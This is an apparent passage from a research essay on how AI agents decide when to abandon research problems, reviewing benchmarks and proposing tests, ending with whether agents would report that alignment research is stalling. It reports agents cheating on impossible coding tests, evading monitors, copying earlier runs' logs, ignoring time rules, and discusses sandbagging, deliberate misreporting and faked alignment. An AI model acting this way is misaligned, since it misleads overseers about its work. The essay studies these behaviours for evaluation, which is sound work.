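An agent is unlikely to test whether an effect is absent if it never considers that possibility. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models research puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. They counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect does not exist. The human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Models still proposed them less often than the human authors when given web search or longer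 extracts from the papers.

Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null results because they learn from the literature, and journals publish few nulls. Training models to please people could also make them reluctant to say no, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. Another possible explanation is that the authors, unlike the models, had already seen preliminary results that hinted at a missing effect.

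This reluctance could make agents quit late. An agent that never considers whether activations might carry no trace of falsehood will keep redesigning its detector. But the agents in the shadow evaluations readily reached negative conclusions, one of them far too readily. Bao and colleagues measured which hypotheses models propose before starting work, not which ones they accept after repeated failure.

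Missing null results may matter more when an agent judges a whole field. Bao and colleagues note that most knowledge of what does not work stays in abandoned notebooks, rejected grants and lab conversations, so little of it reaches a model's training data. An agent that estimates a field's difficulty from published papers will therefore see too few failures and expect the work to be easier than it is. Across nearly 39 million papers from medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising but fell after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the fall.

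### Lost context and misjudged budgets

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long project has to drop or summarize its earlier work. It may then repeat a failed attempt or forget the goal. FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025), a company's review of web research tools, describes two early examples. Perplexity's tool ran variants of one search six times and kept finding the same sources. OpenAI's tool sometimes accumulated so much text that it answered a different question from the one asked.

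Molinaro and colleagues tested the effect of memory by letting models see only 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the potion game's 188 trials. Most models became worse at brewing potions, but their choice of goals hardly changed. Similarly, the two main shadow-evaluation runs failed in much the same way, although one agent lost far more context to restarts than the other. Losing context probably harms the quality of an agent's attempts more than its decisions about when to stop.

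Some mathematics systems keep a permanent record to avoid such losses. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes several, including RMA, which stores proof revisions and unresolved issues, and Ansatz, which stores plans and counterexamples. But a record can also preserve a failure that was logged by mistake. In a case from *Viva La Vida* (2026), three language models were assigned to review a proof. Two found real flaws, and the third never reviewed it because of a connection error, but the software stored all three results as identical rejections. This proof was wrong anyway, but the same fault could record a rejection of a correct proof.

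Evidence about how agents use time and money comes mostly from the shadow evaluations, where all the agents used their budgets badly. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. But an agent might also leave some of its budget unused because it has no promising ideas. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent new ideas just before it stops. If it then uses the time well, it had run short of ideas rather than misjudged its budget.

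### Pressure to deliver a finished product

Instructions can make it hard for an agent to admit failure. *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with prompts that said each question had an answer and asked for a best effort at a complete one. These prompts give a model no reason to consider that the goal may be out of reach and no clear way to report that it is stuck. By contrast, a prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026) forbids guessing, treats a correct answer with flawed reasoning as a failure, and lets the model state which partial results it has proved.

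Training could have the same effect if graders reward finished work more than an honest report of failure. The shadow evaluations cannot separate the two influences because their instructions also required a paper.

Giving an agent more freedom to admit failure may not be enough, because it also has to know when it has failed. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, prompting GPT to look for bugs lowered its confidence almost equally for good and bad patches. Inviting an agent to report failure could similarly make it quit more often without making it better at choosing which projects to quit.

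### Holding agents to a direction

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to prevent early quitting with strict rules. Their system, Station, simulates a research community of six agents: three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own questions, order experiments from a coding assistant, exchange messages and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every active agent receives one update and gives one response.

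A GPT agent becomes the Supervisor and stops doing research when it publishes its first paper, if there isn't already a Supervisor. The other agents must each send it a proposal and commit to a direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor normally checks on them every ten ticks but may not suggest directions. If an agent reports bugs or negative results and asks to change direction early, the Supervisor must refuse unless continuing is impossible, for instance because an essential software package is unavailable. After a refusal, the agent must fix the bug, investigate further or try another version of the same idea.

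The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent pause every 50 ticks and review its own record as an outside human expert would. GPT-5.5 writes every review, whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had found GPT agents more rigorous and neutral. The software randomly picks one of eleven prompts, which cover topics such as overclaiming, planning and breaking a problem into parts.

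The prompt on pivot speed asks whether the agent has been changing direction after a few failures it did not understand, or has become stuck on one class of methods. The agent must then write, save and follow a "pivot policy", which is close to writing its own stopping rule. Du and Chung analyzed 92 reflections, and only about eight of them used this prompt if the software picks the prompts equally often. They do not evaluate the policies that agents wrote.

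To test Station, Du and Chung took research questions from three recent conference papers and withheld the results. Station's reports recovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings on average. Two other research systems, which had at least as much experiment time, recovered between 14% and 21%. One question was whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. Removing the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together reduced recovery on that question from 75.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about two findings out of eleven, and the average time an agent spent on one direction fell from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks.

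This comparison covers one question, with three runs of each version, and cannot show which mechanism helped or that persistence was the reason. Proposals to the Supervisor had to cite earlier papers from the archive, and that requirement alone could have led agents to build on each other's work. Meta Reflection gave the Gemini and Claude agents a second opinion from another model. After 71.7% of reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their current direction, but Du and Chung give no such figure for agents that did not reflect.

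The timing of the findings suggests that whatever helped the agents helped mostly early, and that long persistence added little. By tick 100, Station had recovered 72.4% of the findings on the planning question, more than the version without the two mechanisms recovered in 300 ticks. Across all three questions, the average rose only from 61.2% at tick 100 to 62.7% at the end.

The mechanisms also did not ensure that agents chose good questions. One of the planning paper's authors rated the 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings and gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. The Supervisor approves almost any complete and relevant proposal, so it holds agents to weak questions as firmly as to strong ones. The 75% figure reflects one person's judgment, however, and may not hold for the proposals that did overlap.

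Agents that commit to a question can also test it poorly. Station's agents studied the open question of how a model can pick up another model's fondness for cats by training on number sequences the other model generated. They found that the fondness transferred best when the model's trainable add-on was medium-sized. Du and Chung report that this pattern disappeared in later work by Lawrence Feng, which used enough data and a learning rate suited to each add-on size. Larger add-ons had seemed to fail because of how the agents trained them.

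Persistence also looks better on these three questions than it might elsewhere, because each question had findings to recover. In Banchio and Malladi's model, a bad result is a weaker reason to stop when someone has already succeeded.

### Rules that ignore the agent's confidence

Station's Supervisor is a language model, so its decisions depend on a model's judgment. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fixed rules in software that stores tools and instructions from a coding agent's earlier tasks. Before the agent first attempts a new task, the software counts the stored entries that match. If there are fewer than two, it has the agent research the problem first. This rule doesn't depend on whether the agent believes it knows the answer, so overconfidence cannot affect this step.

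Phronix also measures progress on tasks that are still failing, by recording how far each attempt gets through the plan's ordered list of steps. An agent starts with three attempts. It can get up to two more for reaching a step that no earlier attempt reached, and one more for failing in a new way, up to a total of five. The task ends after two identical failures in a row or a repeated patch.

Devarajan and colleagues tried this on 30 coding tasks with three GPT models. Unsolved tasks ended after 2.7 to 3.2 attempts on average. Starting with an empty store, GPT-5.4 solved 67% of tasks, compared with 29% without Phronix. But the researchers measured only one attempt per task without Phronix, so the extra attempts and the stored tools could explain the improvement. They did not test the stopping rule separately. To learn whether it stops agents too early, they would have to let some of the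 stopped tasks continue.

When agents started with a full store, a fault in the test environment kept them from ever solving a few tasks from the astronomy package Astropy on the first attempt, but they solved these tasks on the second. An agent that stopped after one failure would have solved none of them.

Two identical failures can also come from one bug. If the ten detectors in the earlier example all fail because of the same scoring code, this rule will stop the agent after the second failure, before it has learned anything about its approach. And reaching a later step is progress only if the plan can lead to the goal. So in research, an agent using this kind of rule needs to run a positive control first and check the plan separately.

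In TasteVal, one model wrote stopping conditions for its own experiments. These were more flexible because the model could fit them to each experiment, but their quality depended on the model's judgment.

### Agents without the failed history

A company could also give the original question to a new agent that has not seen the failed attempts. This would help more with lock-in than with a shortage of ideas.

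Station does something similar. An agent leaves after at most 150 ticks, and its replacement spends its first 20 ticks without access to the shared papers or the other agents. It may still inherit earlier agents' private notes if it continues their line of work. Du and Chung did not test what this isolation contributes.

One system compared with Station also kept its agents independent. Its prompt, adapted from one OpenAI used to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, told the lead agent not to reveal its favored hypothesis to new agents during early exploration. The system recovered only 15.4% of the findings. Independence was clearly not enough, but the system differed from Station in many other ways, so this result does not show that independence is useless.

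A new agent may also waste time repeating old mistakes. One compromise is to give it the raw results and a list of known bugs but withhold the first agent's conclusions. In the detector project, the new agent would learn what each design scored and that the scoring code once had a bug, but not that the first agent had decided detection was impossible.

### Systems that may return no answer

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia drafts a solution, then repeatedly checks it and corrects any errors until it passes. Such a loop needs a limit in case the agent cannot solve the problem. When it reaches the limit, the system can return its best flawed attempt or nothing.

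Returning nothing saves readers from checking a bad proof, but only if the system can recognize one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined two of Aletheia's proofs for the seventh First Proof problem. One contained a fatal error hidden well enough that the proof could easily have looked finished. The other was valid, but the paper's checking agent failed to approve it in three runs. The agent approved it only after the researchers supplied a missing assumption and a sketch of the known solution. Without that help, a system that returned only proofs this agent approved would have returned nothing for a problem it had solved.

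The check should be stricter when a wrong answer would do more harm. If a wrong proof wastes three times as much value as a correct one creates, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. An overconfident system, like the Gemini reviewers in the coding study, will overestimate that chance and answer too often.

Readers also learn little about the problem from an empty answer, because the system may have run out of time, found a gap it could not close, or come to doubt the statement itself. Whoever takes over needs to know which of these happened. The partial solutions that *Discover and Prove* allows are more useful because they include what the system proved.

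### When one remedy undoes another

Forcing an agent to continue helps if its ideas are mostly good and it gives up too soon, but does harm if they are mostly bad. In the earlier three-explanation example, an agent that quits after two failures earns 7.7 on average. A rule that makes it keep trying until it succeeds or has made ten attempts raises this to 18.1. But if the approach has an 80% chance of being wrong instead of 20%, and a 10% chance each of being easy or hard, quitting after two failures roughly breaks even, while the ten-attempt rule loses about 4 on average.

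It also matters whether the agent commits to an approach or to a whole project. A supervisor might have helped the drift agent by making it stick with its early approaches, but making it stick with its paper would have done harm. An agent should therefore commit to one specific approach and set an end date for that commitment.

Station does set an end date, but it then makes continuing easier than changing. To continue, an agent only has to declare that it is extending its proposal, while to change it must write a new proposal, survey the archive again and wait for approval. The opposite design would protect new ideas for 60 ticks and then require the agent to justify any further work. A new agent that had not worked on the project could judge that justification. Du and Chung did not test such a design.

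Station's prompts also discourage agents from concluding that a goal is out of reach. Every reflection includes the instruction to "never make a global impossibility claim", and one prompt lists trying to formally rule out a doubtful method as a waste of effort. These instructions would have stopped the drift agent from claiming that no detector could exist, but they would also discourage an agent from saying that its problem is impossible when it really is. Even if that agent recorded the evidence, the agent that writes Station's final report may leave out negative results unless they are important to the main story.

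## How can an agent's judgment of tractability be tested?

To find out whether a supervisor or a stopping rule helps an agent, researchers need a test that separates good decisions to quit from bad ones. Counting solved tasks cannot do this, because an agent may solve many tasks and still spend most of its budget on hopeless ones. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure quitting directly, but they use single tasks, most of them far shorter than a research project.

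### Direct tests of quitting

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) describes AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 small tasks modeled on the work of a research intern. One task tests the "courage to quit". The agent reads the logs of five runs in which adjusting two training settings failed to make a language model better at telling positive sentences from negative ones. The loss curves have leveled off. The agent has to summarize the runs, recommend either more tuning or a different approach, and support its advice with evidence from the logs. It passes only if it recommends that the tuning stop.

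The best agents passed 76.9% of the tasks in the category that contains this one. That score is weak evidence about quitting, because the category also covers refusing to falsify data or hide failed experiments. This task is also easier than the decision a research agent faces. In the task, the agent is explicitly asked whether to continue or stop, and the failed runs are someone else's. On a real project, the agent has to raise that question itself, about work it chose.

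AARRI-Bench grades many answers by searching for particular words, so a sound answer can fail. In the task on falsifying data, an agent using Kimi K2.6 left the data alone and called the requested change scientific misconduct. It failed because its written response contained none of the phrases the grader searched for, such as "cannot" or "will not".

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks that no agent can complete honestly. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions may imply that a function should return 2, while a test requires 3. Agents were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so any solution that passes is a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks with one altered test value, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted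 each other.

This cheating became less common when Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a message asking for human help, which ended the run. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An agent may therefore keep working on an impossible task only because it has no permission to stop, which the agents in the shadow evaluations also lacked.

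ImpossibleBench measures cheating, so it cannot show how soon an agent recognizes that a task is impossible. An agent that tries honestly until its turns run out scores the same 0% as one that spots the contradiction immediately. The contradiction is also plainly visible, whereas a research agent usually has to run experiments to discover that an approach is wrong.

### Why dead ends are not enough

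An agent that quits every task would pass the courage-to-quit task and never cheat on ImpossibleBench, so a test also needs solvable tasks to distinguish this agent from one with excellent judgment. Both benchmarks partly address this problem. Zhong and colleagues also report scores on the original, solvable versions of the ImpossibleBench tasks. AARRI-Bench includes a task in which a method scores 41.2 against a baseline of 55.8 because of faults in its setup, and the agent has to find and repair them rather than conclude that the method is bad. But that task differs from the courage-to-quit task in almost every way, so an agent could pass one and fail the other for reasons unrelated to its judgment of when to quit.

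*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 matched pairs of everyday tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a version it should decline, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

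Some agents in this test declined too late, for instance after canceling a flight and then finding that they could not book the replacement. A research agent makes a similar mistake if it uses its whole budget before reporting that the goal is out of reach, so a test should record when the agent stops as well as whether it does.

Pairs are still too simple for research because they only show whether an agent acts or declines. They can't distinguish between the responses an agent may need when its approach has stalled, which include repairing the test, changing the approach, asking for a larger budget and giving up.

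### Matched projects

A better test would use four versions of the same project. A tester could adapt the detector project to use statements about an invented country, so that no agent can judge them from memory. The tester would decide whether the information about which statements are true is in a marker added to the activations, in a set of reference documents, or nowhere.

| Version | What the tester builds | Good response |
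|---|---|---|
| Solvable | A clear marker in the activations | Repair the scoring code and rerun the designs |
| Solvable only by another method | No marker, but reference documents that contain the facts | Backtrack and use the documents |
| Very hard | A marker so faint that finding it takes fifty times more data | Report a new forecast, and continue only if the prize justifies it |
| Impossible | No marker, no relevant documents, and labels set by coin flips | Stop and explain the obstacle |

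All four versions start with the same log of ten failed detectors with similar scores. They also have the same bug in the scoring code, so the agent can't identify the version by finding it. The versions begin to produce different evidence only after the agent fixes the bug. An agent that quits immediately fails the first two versions, and one that never quits fails the last.

The tester also has to check the labels. A reference solution can show that the first two versions are solvable within the budget. But difficulty depends on the agent, so the tester should also run each agent several times on each version. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with number puzzles, counting a puzzle as solvable for a model if it succeeded in more than half of repeated attempts. They then scored whether the model answered or refused each puzzle, separately for solvable and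 unsolvable ones. When they prompted Qwen3-32B to admit when it could not solve a puzzle, it refused only about 30% of the hardest puzzles that it could not solve, and about 10% of those it could.

Testers can control the details of invented projects, but these projects may be easier to diagnose than real ones. Published research can provide more realistic cases. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes all 39 of its tasks from published papers, so each has at least one known solution. Realistic impossible projects are harder to find. The most reliable ones would come from theorems, such as the proof that one family of arguments cannot improve a known bound.

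### Forecasts and a real option to stop

The tester asks the agent for three probabilities at fixed points, such as the start and after each quarter of the budget: the chance that the current approach will succeed within the remaining budget, the chance that any approach will, and the chance that the goal could be reached with a hundred times the budget. As evidence comes in, an agent with good judgment should lower only the first number in the version that needs another method, the first two in the very hard version, and all three in the impossible version. An agent with the "cold feet" that Kaddour and colleagues found would lower its estimates by similar amounts in every version.

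Asking an agent these questions during a run could prompt it to reconsider. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by recording each run to its end before asking anything. They then show the same model each partial record and ask how much more budget the task needs, or whether finishing is impossible. They can check every answer because they already know how the run ended.

The tasks included puzzles, web searches and software repairs. Stopping each run when the model first labeled the task "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the warnings came late. In runs that would fail, models still labeled the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. "Impossible" mostly meant impossible within a fixed limit, such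 as 2,500 tokens for a puzzle, so these results are more about budgets than about unreachable goals.

An agent that recognizes failure when asked may not stop unprompted. The test therefore needs a second set of runs without the questions, in which the agent can end the project at any time. Its instructions should say that a well-supported decision to stop counts as a valid result. Stopping should also have a benefit, such as letting the agent spend the remaining budget on another project, because otherwise it has no reason to stop before the budget runs out.

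### Continuing what the agent abandoned

To learn what an agent missed by abandoning a branch (one line of work within a project), the tester can save the workspace when the agent quits and have another copy continue. The copy should see the results so far but not the decision to quit, which might discourage it. Kanke applied the same principle by running every proposed experiment.

Continuing a branch once is not enough to judge whether the agent should have quit it. Suppose continuing loses the agent 10 points, success earns it 50, and the branch has a 30% chance of success. Continuing is worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 points on average, so quitting is a mistake, but a single continued run would fail 70% of the time and make quitting look right. The tester can estimate the chance of success by continuing the same branch several times, or average the results over many branches.

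If continuing every abandoned branch is impractical, the tester can continue a random sample. A training method in *Divergent Paths* (2026) has a similar safeguard. It ends a run early when a model predicts the outcome with high confidence, but can force a set number of runs in each group to finish. But small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent abandons 56 branches and two of a random 14 succeed when continued, the best estimate is that eight of the 56 would have succeeded, but the true number could plausibly be from two to more than 20.

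### Scoring the decisions

Suppose a test has 100 stalled branches, of which 30 would succeed if continued. Continuing a branch subtracts 10 points from the agent's score, and each success adds 50. Continuing all of them scores 30 × 50 − 100 × 10 = 500, and stopping all of them scores 0. An agent with perfect judgment would continue only the 30 that would succeed and score 30 × (50 − 10) = 1,200.

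| Policy | Good branches continued | Bad branches continued | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Continue everything | 30 | 70 | 30% | 500 |
| Agent A | 24 | 20 | 74% | 760 |
| Agent B | 15 | 2 | 83% | 580 |
| Perfect judgment | 30 | 0 | 100% | 1,200 |

Agent A earns 24 × 40 − 20 × 10 = 760. The best fixed policy, continuing every branch, earns 500, so agent A gains 260 of the 700 points that better judgment could add, or 37%. Agent B makes more correct decisions but gains only 11% of those points, because it abandons half of the good branches. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure here because abandoning a good branch loses 40 points, while continuing a bad one loses only 10.

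The score also depends on what share of the branches would succeed. Suppose only 10 of the 100 would, and agent A still continues 80% of the good branches and 29% of the bad ones. It now earns about 63. The best fixed policy, stopping every branch, earns nothing, and perfect judgment would earn 400, so agent A closes only 16% of the gap between them, even though its skill hasn't changed. Testers should publish both continuation rates so that a company can calculate the score for its own projects and prices.

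The forecasts need a separate score because profit alone cannot distinguish poor forecasts from poor decisions. With these payoffs, an agent should continue when the chance of success is above 10/50, or 20%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a mathematical paper with the same main title as the study by Guan and colleagues, analyzes this kind of rule for a model that can abstain partway through its reasoning. An agent might lose money because it forecasts 15% and continues anyway, which is a decision problem, or because it forecasts 60% for hopeless branches, which is a forecasting problem.

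A test also needs enough cases. To tell an agent that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, the number of cases per group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78,

or roughly 80. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 cases per group, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290.

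These numbers assume independent cases, but branches from one project are not independent. If each project supplies ten branches and the correlation between their results is 0.3, about 300 branches from 30 projects provide as much information as 80 independent cases. Giving both agents the same saved branches can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

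A full test of one agent would need 320 projects, 80 in each of the four versions. At about $1,200 each, roughly what the two main shadow evaluations cost, the total would be about $380,000 before any continued runs. Starting from saved logs of stalled projects would be much cheaper, but it would not test whether an agent notices a stall in its own work.

### Testing judgments about whole fields

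A tester cannot make four matched versions of a real field, but can ask an agent for dated forecasts of the field's progress and check them later. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds such questions from 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Some ask whether a particular result will appear by a given date. On these questions, for advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57.0% of the time.

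This result may be weak evidence about whether models can judge how tractable a field is. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its cutoff, which its training data could have included. Many of the false statements slightly alter a real finding, for example by changing whether a class of drugs strengthens the effect of opioids in mice. A model could correctly predict rapid progress on painkillers and still get that detail wrong.

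All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months in GPT-5.4's case. The test's design could produce some of this error, because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. For example, if advances are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a forecaster could reasonably predict five years for each. But those that arrive within two years take one year on average, so a test limited to them would make the forecaster's predictions look four years too late.

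In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about something closer to whole fields. They gave models the literature on 52 topics up to a series of cutoff dates, asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next, and compared those ideas with later papers. But researchers may pursue an idea that doesn't work, and a vague idea is easier to match. Qwen2.5 scored above GPT-4.1 and made broader forecasts, although they could not determine how much the breadth raised its score.

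A direct test of an agent's judgment starts with experts listing open problems before anyone makes a forecast. For each problem, the agent states the chance of a solution within two years, given a stated amount of effort. If the effort weren't specified, the forecast would depend on how many people will try the problem as well as how hard it is. After the first year, the tester reveals which problems have been solved and asks again about the rest. If far fewer were solved than the agent predicted, despite the stated effort, an agent that recognizes the field is harder than expected should lower its forecasts for similar problems.

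Waiting for results takes years, so testers often want to use past cases instead. They give the model a cutoff date, such as January 2023, and tell it to ignore everything it knows from after that date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 general forecasting questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models could have learned in training and questions whose answers they could not. The models' written reasoning usually showed no sign of the later knowledge, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

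That study's comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 shows the effect. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek, whose training data ran past that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On later questions that neither model could know the answers to, DeepSeek did slightly worse. A tester can run the same check on research forecasts by comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same problems.

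The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that people who write questions about the past know what happened next. If a test dated 2025 asks whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis will be disproved within two years, an agent can infer that something may have happened to it. Adding similar questions with the opposite outcome only partly solves this problem. The same paper found that searches restricted to old pages can still favor pages that later events made relevant, so an agent in a historical test should search a frozen copy of the literature.

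The safest test questions are about events after a model's training ended, but some of them become unusable with each new model because it is trained on later data. Researchers can store forecasts from today's agents and score them when the results arrive. This takes little effort, but the agents will be out of date by then.

Testing agents in artificial worlds avoids the wait. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, including a chemistry and an ecology, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. An agent has up to 24 hours to experiment and can stop when it believes it has found every law. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but the ecology, physics and genetics worlds had laws that no model found. Each world resembles a small field, with several related problems and shared methods.

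The invented worlds do not yet test judgment of tractability, because the score counts only the laws an agent finds, takes the best of three runs and subtracts nothing for false laws. A tester could measure it by asking the agent, when it stops, how many laws remain and how likely it is to find another in the next hour, then letting it continue to see whether it does. The agent's expectations about a real field would still depend on the field's history and researchers, which an invented world lacks.

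### Threats to validity

An agent may quit because it recognizes that it is being tested, which the instructions can reveal, rather than because of the evidence. In one part of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told to implement the function and leave the tests alone, but 1% of the time when told to look for flawed tests and stop if it found any. All matched versions should therefore have the same instructions, which should include a general option to stop but no other hint that the goal may be impossible. The tester can also hide some cases among ordinary projects and compare the agent's decisions there with those in the openly labeled test.

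Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. An agent could quit a project it is able to finish, or report a low chance of success to avoid the work. A high quitting rate on solvable versions would show a problem but not its cause. The tester can help identify the cause by having another developer's model continue from the same saved point, since a second copy of the same model might hold back in the same way. The tester can also change the reward for success. If the agent then solves projects it had called hopeless, its earlier failures were not due to a lack of ability.

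An agent can also appear better than it is. A reported success on an impossible version must be a mistake or a cheat, so these versions are useful even to a tester who cares mainly about the solvable ones. Other models are less reliable at catching cheats. The ones Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on software tasks. Runs also have to be isolated from each other. Some of Rowstron and Chadha's agents looked for the logs of earlier runs when they could reach them, and could have copied results from those logs instead of discovering them.

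An agent's good decision can look bad if its budget is unclear. In a materials task by Rowstron and Chadha, each experiment after the fifteenth lowered the score. Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35 when both could write code. Gemini found better materials, so whether it should have stopped sooner depends on the penalty for each extra experiment. The agent needs to know that penalty, the remaining budget and the value of success before it starts.

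Telling agents the limits may not be enough. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the shadow evaluations ignored explicit rules on how long to explore. The software should therefore enforce the limits and record whether an agent chose to stop or ran out of money. HopRefusalBench, a search benchmark described in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), treats these as separate outcomes.

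Human graders who know that a branch later succeeded may think that quitting was foolish, even if nothing in the log suggested it would succeed. Graders should therefore see only what the agent had seen when it decided, and should estimate the probability of success before learning the outcome. Their estimates also provide a human baseline. If experts reading the same log give a 10% chance to a branch that later succeeded, the agent's decision to abandon it was unlucky rather than careless.

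Finally, some goals labeled impossible are possible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 supposedly impossible tasks by removing every tool that three models had all used to solve the original task. But a task may not need a tool just because all three models used it. Human reviewers confirmed the label for just over 94% of a sample of 283 tasks. Some of the tested models answered correctly without the removed tools, perhaps because they had memorized the answers.

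The best model in that study wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, so the overall conclusion holds even if up to 6% of the labels are wrong. Those labeling errors would matter much more for an agent that was wrong only 5% of the time. Labels are more likely to be wrong when they rest only on repeated human failure. A tester in 2025 could have listed a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT as an impossible goal, then penalized an agent for correctly continuing to look for one. Testers should label a goal impossible only if a proof or the construction of the test rules it out. They should label the rest "unsolved" with a date, and keep the agents' original forecasts so that they can rescore them if someone finds a solution.

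## Would AI agents report that alignment research is harder than expected?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. AI companies plan to have AI agents do much of this work. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too few and too slow to do it alone. *The Checklist*, an outline of what success at AI safety would involve, also predicts that broadly superhuman models will have adequate safeguards only if AI first speeds up safety research.

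*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that such a program can fail even if no agent sabotages it. If the researchers know they have not found a solution, the company can hold back its next model. But if their work contains errors that nobody notices, the company may release a dangerous model believing it is safe. If the research stalls, which of these happens depends partly on whether the agents recognize and report the stall.

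Suppose a company thinks a safety method has a 50% chance of working on its next model. Its agents report progress on 95% of the methods that will work and 30% of the methods that won't. A report of progress should then raise the company's estimate to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If the agents instead report progress on 80% of the methods that won't work, the estimate should rise only to 54%. A company that assumes the 30% rate when the true rate is 80% will therefore be 76% confident when it should be 54% confident.

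### What would show that alignment is out of reach?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training on human ratings, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to sound the alarm.

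The essay names the failure of safety techniques as a key indicator of the pessimistic scenario, but warns that this scenario may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model might pass even very hard tests because it is aligned or because it is pretending to be. If both kinds of model would pass, passing is only weak evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought telling them apart would be nearly impossible with most approaches but "merely very difficult" with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network.

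The essay does not specify how many techniques would have to fail, or for how long. Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos therefore applies, since supporters of a failing line of work can always ask for more time. The indicator also depends on honest and competent reporting. If agents run most of the experiments, they will usually be the first to see a technique fail.

The worry that they would not report it rests on four premises:

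- Much alignment work has no checkable measure of success.
- Agents drift toward work that has one.
- Developers and agents may both gain from good news.
- A misaligned agent might misreport its results on purpose.

### Work without a checkable measure

Developers cannot safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models with deliberate flaws, and judge what the results imply for the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgment hard to supervise, because it has no clear criteria and people get it wrong in systematic ways. They put steering a body of research in the same category, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing. An agent would need this skill to recognize that a field is harder than expected.

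Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. In "normal science", researchers judge experiments and hypotheses against data, or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as developing an overall safety strategy, they can only think and argue, and experts often still disagree. Alignment research includes all three. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers can ultimately check progress in AI capabilities against revenue or chip production, but must rely on possibly faulty human judgment to evaluate alignment.

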